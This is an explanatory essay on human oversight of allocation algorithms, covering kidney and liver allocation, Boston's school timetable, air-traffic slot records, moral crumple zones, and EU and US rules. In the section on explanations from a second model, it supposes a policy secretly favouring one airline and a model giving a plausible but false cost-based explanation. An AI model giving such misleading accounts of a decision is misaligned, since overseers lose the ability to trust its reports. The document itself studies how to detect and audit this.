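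In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. The models agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. When each patient had the stronger claim in some respects, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long each patient had waited.

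The models' choices also obscured how much people disagreed. In one set of choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. The models rarely chose a coin toss, even when the researchers offered one. A patient who loses such a decision sees a confident recommendation and may never learn that many people would have chosen differently.

Training on 3,960 examples of people's choices raised one model's accuracy in predicting those choices from 58% to 77%, but the trained models still missed more than three quarters of the cases in which a person wanted to toss a coin. There may also be no stable human answer to learn. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites kidney studies in which individuals' preferences were diverse and unstable.

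An organisation can decide what is fair itself rather than ask a model. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found that several models told to be fair tended to raise total welfare rather than share benefits equally. Models followed a particular standard best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness". Once people have agreed on a formula, an ordinary optimiser can apply it too. The language model is then most useful for turning people's written requests into numbers, which they should be able to check and correct.

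### Boston's school start times

Boston's school buses are a shared resource, because one bus can serve several schools if they start at different times. If three schools each need 10 buses, the district needs 30 when they all start at 8:00, but 10 may be enough when they start an hour apart. When a school moves to a popular time, the district therefore has to add buses or move another school to a less popular time.

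In 2017 researchers at MIT worked on bus routes and school start times for the district. Using their routing software, the district took 50 buses off the road that autumn and saved almost $5 million, without increasing the average student's walking or riding time, according to *From School Buses to Start Times*. The district then used their software to choose new start times.

Superintendent Tommy Chang hoped that up to 80% of high schools could start after 8:00. In Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*, he said that the community had asked for this and that research supported it. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) explains that early starts harm teenagers' learning and that the MIT researchers had found the existing schedule inequitable. In December 2017, the Boston School Committee approved the first changes to start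 times in 30 years, affecting 85% of schools.

Many younger children would have had to start earlier. Hundreds of parents packed a committee meeting, and press reports collected by Quest Parents, a Boston parents' site, quote one parent saying, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." Some said they might have to leave the city. A statement on the same site called the decision racially inequitable and likely to harm families of colour, although the district had presented equity as one of its aims. Committee members called on the board to revisit the decision. According to Best Practice AI, the district never implemented the plan.

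Much of the parents' dispute was with the objectives that people had given the algorithm, although the parents blamed the algorithm itself. It may have done exactly what the district asked. The software showed district staff what a policy would cost and how many students it would affect, but parents had good reason to object once they saw the effect on their own school. Chang may also have been right that people wanted high schools to start later. Someone can support that and still oppose a 7:30 start for a six-year-old, so a consultation that covers only the benefit will overstate support for the plan.

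Giving one school its old time back would have taken buses from others, so individual appeals could not have solved the problem, and parents could effectively contest only the whole plan. By stopping it, they protected families the change would have hurt, but they also preserved a schedule that the researchers had found inequitable. Many parents felt strongly enough to pack the meeting, but the turnout was no guide to how many families would have gained, since people who expect a modest improvement have less reason to spend an evening defending it.

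### Britain's liver offering scheme

Until 2018, British transplant centres received livers by geographic zone and chose among their own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme for livers from brain-dead donors.

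For most patients, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from two statistical models. One estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long they would survive after receiving the liver on offer. The score depends on the difference between the two estimates. According to Age Discrimination Info, the calculation uses 21 factors about the patient and seven about the donor. The sickest patients, who are likely to die within days, are on a separate list and come first.

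The British Liver Trust tells patients that a scheme could favour those most likely to die without a transplant, or those likely to live longest after one. The benefit score combines these goals. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates also evened out across age groups, but more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones.

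Critics attribute part of this shift to the score counting only the next five years. Statisticians set that limit because they lacked longer-term data. The invented figures below show how much it can matter.

| Expected years of life | Without transplant | With transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30, next five years only | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Patient aged 65, next five years only | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
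| Patient aged 30, whole life | 8 | 35 | 27 |
| Patient aged 65, whole life | 1.6 | 12 | 10.4 |

An older patient can rank above a younger one for a transplant when benefit is counted over five years, but below them when it is counted over a lifetime. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups argue that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people, and ask for more weight on later years. Their complaint is partly about facts, since more data now exist, and partly about the rule, since data can't determine how much a year of life in 2050 should count. Older patients would also have grounds to object to a longer horizon, because they may die sooner without a transplant.

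Age Discrimination Info acknowledges that younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so the scheme did not cause the whole age gap in waiting times. Critics therefore need to compare waiting times before and after the change, though the earlier gap doesn't answer the objection to the five-year limit.

NHS Blood and Transplant presented the scheme at roadshows, had a letter sent to patients on the waiting list and published monitoring reports. It also answered common questions in *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018), where it said that nobody could accurately predict how long a patient would wait. A patient who read all this could learn how the scheme worked but would find it hard to tell why a particular liver had gone to someone else.

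The documented changes to the scheme came from the people who ran it. Statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to update the score's estimates, and their investigation led them to the choice of years for the baseline group of patients. In spring 2021 the Liver Advisory Group, the expert committee responsible for the scheme, agreed to use patients registered from 2013 to 2016, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. New estimates took effect in October 2022. The five-year limit was still in place when the patient groups responded in September 2025.

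The rules could change much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the medical team and the group's chair agreed that centres could consider any of their patients for an offered liver, not only the patient the scheme had selected. This arrangement ended in July, according to the 90-month monitoring report. The patient groups' objection concerned who might live, but they had no such direct way to get a decision.

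### Acceptance, better decisions and gaming

Disclosure does not reliably win acceptance, because people who learn more sometimes find more to object to. Lee and colleagues warn that designers who notice this might show less to the people who receive the least. A better reason to disclose a rule is that outsiders can find its weak points, as the patient groups did with the five-year limit. There is more evidence that giving people the power to change the result raises acceptance, but it comes from small groups that could talk to everyone affected.

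Neither line of evidence shows that decisions improve. Nobody measured whether the five groups that changed their food allocation got a better one, and Boston's parents stopped a plan without producing an alternative. An appeal that corrects a fact probably improves a decision, provided staff check the claim and rerun the whole allocation, but pressure from whoever complains most can make the decision worse.

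People can also learn from disclosure how to game a rule. Some of Lee and Baykal's participants already misstated their preferences to get what they wanted, but often failed because they couldn't predict what others would enter. Participants in the 2019 experiment saw everyone's entries only after the algorithm had used them, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would exploit that information in a second round.

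The risk of publishing an allocation rule depends on who controls the inputs. Patients can't make themselves older to gain a higher score under the liver scheme, but the scheme has also considered whether they are in hospital, which depends partly on a doctor's decision. An airline alone decides what cost of delay to report. An organisation can publish its rule with little risk if staff can check the inputs against independent records. Otherwise, it should at least keep rivals' current reports confidential until the allocation is over.

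A trial with repeated allocations and real stakes would provide much of the missing evidence. An airspace authority could randomly assign whole weeks to decisions alone, decisions with an explanation, or decisions with an explanation and a quick appeal. It would need to ask airlines whether they accepted the results, and also measure how many errors the appeals corrected, how much they delayed other flights, and whether exaggerated requests increased in the following weeks.

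## Records, law and responsibility

An appeal that arrives before 10:05 can still change who gets the slot. Someone who investigates three months later can only find out what happened, and needs evidence to do so. Bharath Gopalaswamy, who writes on space security, argued in The Space Review in August 2026 that most systems don't store enough of it. He wants three records of every important allocation:

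- what the system observed, and how confident it was;
- which options it had, and how each one scored;
- which version of the model was running at that moment.

Gopalaswamy writes about military satellites and missile defence, where software takes milliseconds to apply rules that people wrote months earlier. An airline that lost a slot would need much the same evidence.

### A record for the three flights

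Suppose a cost minimiser gives the 10:05 slot to C, and the flow manager on duty approves. The record might look like this (the version number, confidence figure and approval times are invented).

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| State observed | Planned entries: A 10:00, B 10:01, C 10:02. The sector accepts one flight every five minutes. |
| Confidence | 85% that the weather will keep the sector at this rate until 10:15 |
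| Reported costs | B 20 euros a minute, C 100 euros a minute. Nobody has checked either figure. |
| Option 1, by schedule | B loses 80 euros, C loses 800, total 880 |
| Option 2, B and C swapped | B loses 180 euros, C loses 300, total 480 (chosen) |
| Version | Cost minimiser 4.2, running since 1 March, equal weight for every airline |
| Authority | Flow manager on duty, under the published bad-weather rules |
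| Human action | Opened 09:41:08, accepted 09:41:20, no changes |

Gopalaswamy wants the observed state on file so that a reviewer can tell a poor decision from a decision made on poor information. If C's airline exaggerated its costs, the program worked correctly on a false figure. The record alone doesn't reveal the exaggeration, but an auditor can compare the reported figure with the airline's accounts. By comparing the two options, a reviewer can see that the swap cost B's airline 100 euros, the amount it would need as compensation. The program's version matters because engineers retune these systems, and today's program might give a different answer for March's flights.

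The last entry goes beyond Gopalaswamy's three records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss many serious failures, because these arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or how people carry out oversight. In this example, the log shows that the manager accepted the swap after 12 seconds. With 120 proposals an hour, the manager had only 30 seconds for each, which is too short if a proper check takes 40. The record should therefore also show how many proposals were waiting, because otherwise the quick acceptance just looks careless.

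Listing every option is easy for three flights when the only choice is between B and C, but twenty flights can queue in about 2.4 quintillion orders. A workable record might keep the chosen order, the first-come order and a few alternatives that scored nearly as well. Some optimisers can also store a bound proving that no other order would save more than, say, 2%.

### Explanations from a second model

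A learned policy may never have scored the alternatives in a form anyone can read. Gopalaswamy warns that asking a second model afterwards why C got the slot yields a plausible account rather than a true one.

For example, the policy might have learned in training to favour C's airline. The second model is given the flights, the costs and the result, and generates an explanation that fits them. Its explanation is that the policy was minimising cost, since C's delay costs five times as much per minute as B's. This is false, although both cost figures match the record.

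An investigator can test the explanation by restoring the version that ran that morning and lowering only C's cost. If C still gets the slot at 10 euros a minute, the policy was not minimising cost. The test examines the system that made the decision, although it also happens after the event. It works only if somebody kept the inputs, the version and any random numbers the policy used.

A false explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a study in which explanations with no basis in the algorithm still raised people's trust.

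### Priorities and a named authority

Gopalaswamy also proposes three requirements that the US Department of Defense could write into its contracts. The first is decision provenance, an auditable record of the inputs, the rule or model, the alternatives and the authority claimed. The department would score bidders on it and make the winner demonstrate it before accepting the system. The second is a peacetime agreement between the department and satellite companies on which users come first, when someone may override that order, and what a company receives if the override costs it revenue. The third is a named authority who can order, override and answer for an allocation in a declared emergency, on an existing legal basis.

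In the Santa Clara County case, the last two would have helped more than a record. The fire department knew why its connection was slow, but it couldn't reach anyone at Verizon who would lift the limit. A named authority is less useful when software has to clear a radio channel within 300 seconds, because the authority can then act only through priorities that people set earlier.

### Cost, secrecy and security

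Vendors may object to the cost of keeping such records. Gopalaswamy replies that vendors build what the specification requires, and that a uniform requirement is easier to price before a contract than after an inquiry. Storage costs depend mostly on how often the allocator makes decisions. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, an allocator that makes 120 decisions an hour fills about 53 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A 4G base station that makes a thousand decisions a second would fill about 1.6 million gigabytes. Its operator could store only each version of the rule, totals for each class of customer and a random sample of decisions, so a customer whose call dropped would probably never learn why.

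Gopalaswamy holds that the necessary methods already exist. This is convincing for an optimiser, which compares options by design. A learned policy may give each option a probability, but the probability doesn't show which trade-off produced it. A buyer who insists on meaningful scores may have to choose a different kind of allocator, much as Google chose a readable formula over a neural policy for Borg.

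Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete record gathers airlines' costs or the positions of naval radars in one place. Gopalaswamy accepts that a government may want to be unpredictable to its rivals, but holds that it should still be able to reconstruct its own decisions. That suggests keeping the record and restricting who can read it. The affected party could receive a summary while a cleared auditor reads the whole file. The limits on CBRS records show that even this isn't always possible.

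Records can also help people game or attack a system, for example if C's airline can read what B's airline reported. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets. In their air traffic control template, they call for logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying incidents. Such logs stop a manager from deleting evidence of a favour, but they don't correct a false cost reported by an airline.

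### The moral crumple zone

A record that names the manager makes the manager easy to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title phrase for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and operators misinterpreted the readings they had. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps. Press reports blamed human error, and one mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.

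Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. French investigators listed equipment feedback and training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

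Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. A newspaper headline called the error a "Computer Mistake". The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could only have learned that something was wrong from patients who felt pain.

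Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator was visibly involved. A near-collision in an overloaded sector fits this description. When an allocator makes a less visible error, such as wrongly costing a drone company 5 euros a flight, the greater danger is that nobody answers for it. The public can also suspect the software first, as it did with SMART after the November 2026 ground stop.

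### Blame under approval, veto and rule-setting

When a person must approve each allocation, every allocation has somebody's name on it, so that person is a natural target for blame. Whether the blame is fair depends on what they could see and how long they had to decide. The manager who accepted the swap in 12 seconds could not have known that C's airline had exaggerated its costs. A manager who had ten free minutes and ignored a warning on the screen would deserve some of the blame, whatever the software did.

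A veto can make supervisors appear responsible for allocations they had no time to check. Elish explains that, under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only recognised fault is the pilot's. An allocator's specification could similarly give the supervisor two minutes to cancel each allocation. At 120 allocations an hour, the system would meet its specification each time, but the supervisor would have no time to check dozens of them. In the log, the supervisor would appear to have chosen not to stop them.

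With rule-setting, the person who made the important choice may escape blame. If a manager accepts a plan that overloads a sector and two aircraft come too close, blame may fall on the controller, who was the last person to handle the problem. The record must also name the manager so that they can be held responsible for the plan.

Naming several reviewers in a record can be as unhelpful as naming one. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. A record should therefore show what each reviewer had to check, especially when a recommendation passes through four reviewers.

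### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. A supervisor who accepts a bad allocation is in a similar position, because the software proposed it and the person failed to stop it.

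*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on how people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less liable than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's judged liability.

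If people judge flow managers the same way, a manager who fears blame has a reason to accept the software's proposal whenever it follows the usual order, even when they have information the software lacks. Fear of blame would then strengthen automation bias. But both experiments used short written stories, whereas a real inquiry can examine the manager's screen, workload and training.

Supervisors may not feel the responsibility others assign to them. The drone experiment *Don't blame me* found this for people without a meaningful choice. An organisation that relies on a supervisor's sense of responsibility therefore has to give that supervisor some real control.

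Another of Elish's cases ended in court after she wrote about it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some blame for looking away from the road, but was the only one to receive a criminal penalty despite having the least influence over the car's design.

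### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to include the scores of rejected options, so a log might comply without much of what the three-flight record contains. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. These contents include the times of each use and the people who verified the result.

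Article 14 covers supervision. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Designers have to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These abilities correspond fairly well to causal power and epistemic access. Proving that overseers have them is harder because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, it is difficult to turn such requirements into tests that an inspector can apply.

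Many allocators will fall outside both articles. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which probably excludes a fixed rule such as planned order of entry. For critical infrastructure, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists six high-risk uses: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In these areas, the Act covers only AI systems that serve as safety components. One of its examples is the system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A scheduler that divides the same centre's processors among customers would usually not be covered.

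A 2026 amendment narrowed the high-risk category further. According to the law firm Cooley, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance don't automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. An optimiser that finds cheaper ways to run power plants might usually fit that description, but it could endanger people if it overloaded a line. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of what counts as high-risk, and cautions that the examples aren't exhaustive.

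The amendment also postponed the duties. Technical standards weren't ready, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Gopalaswamy's essay gives 2 August 2026 as the date they took full effect, but the amendment had entered into force six days earlier.

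Some existing systems have longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems used by public authorities and links it to Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market. Cooley presents 2030 more broadly, as the deadline for public-sector systems in general. Cooley adds that a supplier may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on sale before the duties began, provided its design doesn't materially change. It could be hard to judge whether an allocator's design has materially changed. Doubling the weight given to one airline changes a single number and may not count as a new design, but it could move more slots than a complete rewrite of the software.

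### Aviation's separate route

The AI Act's high-risk requirements reach aviation through sector rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares, because Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law. Air traffic isn't among the six infrastructure uses.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the part of the Act that contains Articles 12 and 14. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described the proposal as the first of two stages. EASA (2026) listed it, but no second proposal, when summarising its work for a conference in September.

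EASA sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. At level 1, AI helps people gather information, analyse it or decide, as SMART does. At level 2, it decides or acts itself under human oversight, which resembles veto. At level 3, people have little or no real-time involvement, as with drones that reserve their own airspace. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Consultation closed in August.

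EASA states that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A regulator could ask this of anyone whose safety case depends on one person checking 120 allocations an hour.

Another part of EASA's approach could weaken this scrutiny. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This exemption is sensible when the verification is real, but it also gives organisations a reason to call a hurried approval full verification, because doing so could save them the cost of qualifying the tool.

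### Duties in the United States

US duties that bear on allocation come from separate rules for separate sectors.

| Rule | What it settles in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aviation rule on the pilot in command | The pilot answers for the flight | How much control the automation left the pilot |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | People must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Who gets bandwidth or sensor time |
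| Telecommunications Service Priority | Which circuits carriers restore first | What happens to a hospital that never enrolled |
| CBRS rules | Companies keep most allocation records for at least 60 months | Records that would reveal military movements |

The rule that pilots are responsible for their flights makes it easy to find someone accountable, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld it. In her view, aviation has spread control among pilots, software and designers, but has not spread responsibility to match. A similar rule for flow managers would ensure that someone is accountable for each slot, but it might also make them a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little control over.

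The priority programme does more to protect the person on duty. A technician who restores a hospital's line before a shop's is following a priority order that others set in advance, and doesn't have to defend it alone. Gopalaswamy wants a similar framework for satellite services, because the directive on weapons doesn't cover the software that divides bandwidth among them.

### Green's case against oversight rules

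Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

The second flaw follows from how organisations answer criticism. If outsiders say a model is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an official reviews every recommendation, and the vendor can add that its product only gives advice. When something goes wrong, the front-line operator is held accountable, despite having chosen neither the product nor the workload. The FAA's assurances that people review SMART's recommendations could be true even if the reviewers caught none of its errors.

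Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad for some kinds of allocation. People added value in the inventory experiment and with some of their discounts at Zalando. But these results came from measuring what people did, and an agency that has not made such measurements has no grounds for assuming that its own staff are equally useful.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Afterwards, the agency would monitor how people override the system.

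Suppose an agency has to show, with 95% confidence, that its supervisors catch at least half of wrong allocations, and they actually catch 60%. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs to test them on about 150 errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, supervisors have to review about 15,000 live decisions, which takes about 167 hours at 90 decisions an hour, and somebody has to establish independently which decisions were wrong. Planting errors in one case out of ten cuts the review time to about 17 hours, but supervisors who see an error every few minutes are probably more alert than they would be in normal work.

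The agency would also have to repeat the test after a pass, because supervisors may lose skill and a new version of the software may make different mistakes. Override counts can't replace the test, since a low count may only mean that nobody is checking.

The requirement could also protect bad existing practice. Boston's old school timetable never had to pass a test, although researchers found it inequitable. If only new algorithms must be tested, an agency can avoid testing by keeping its current method. It would be fairer to give the same planted errors to staff working by hand and staff using the software, and compare the results.
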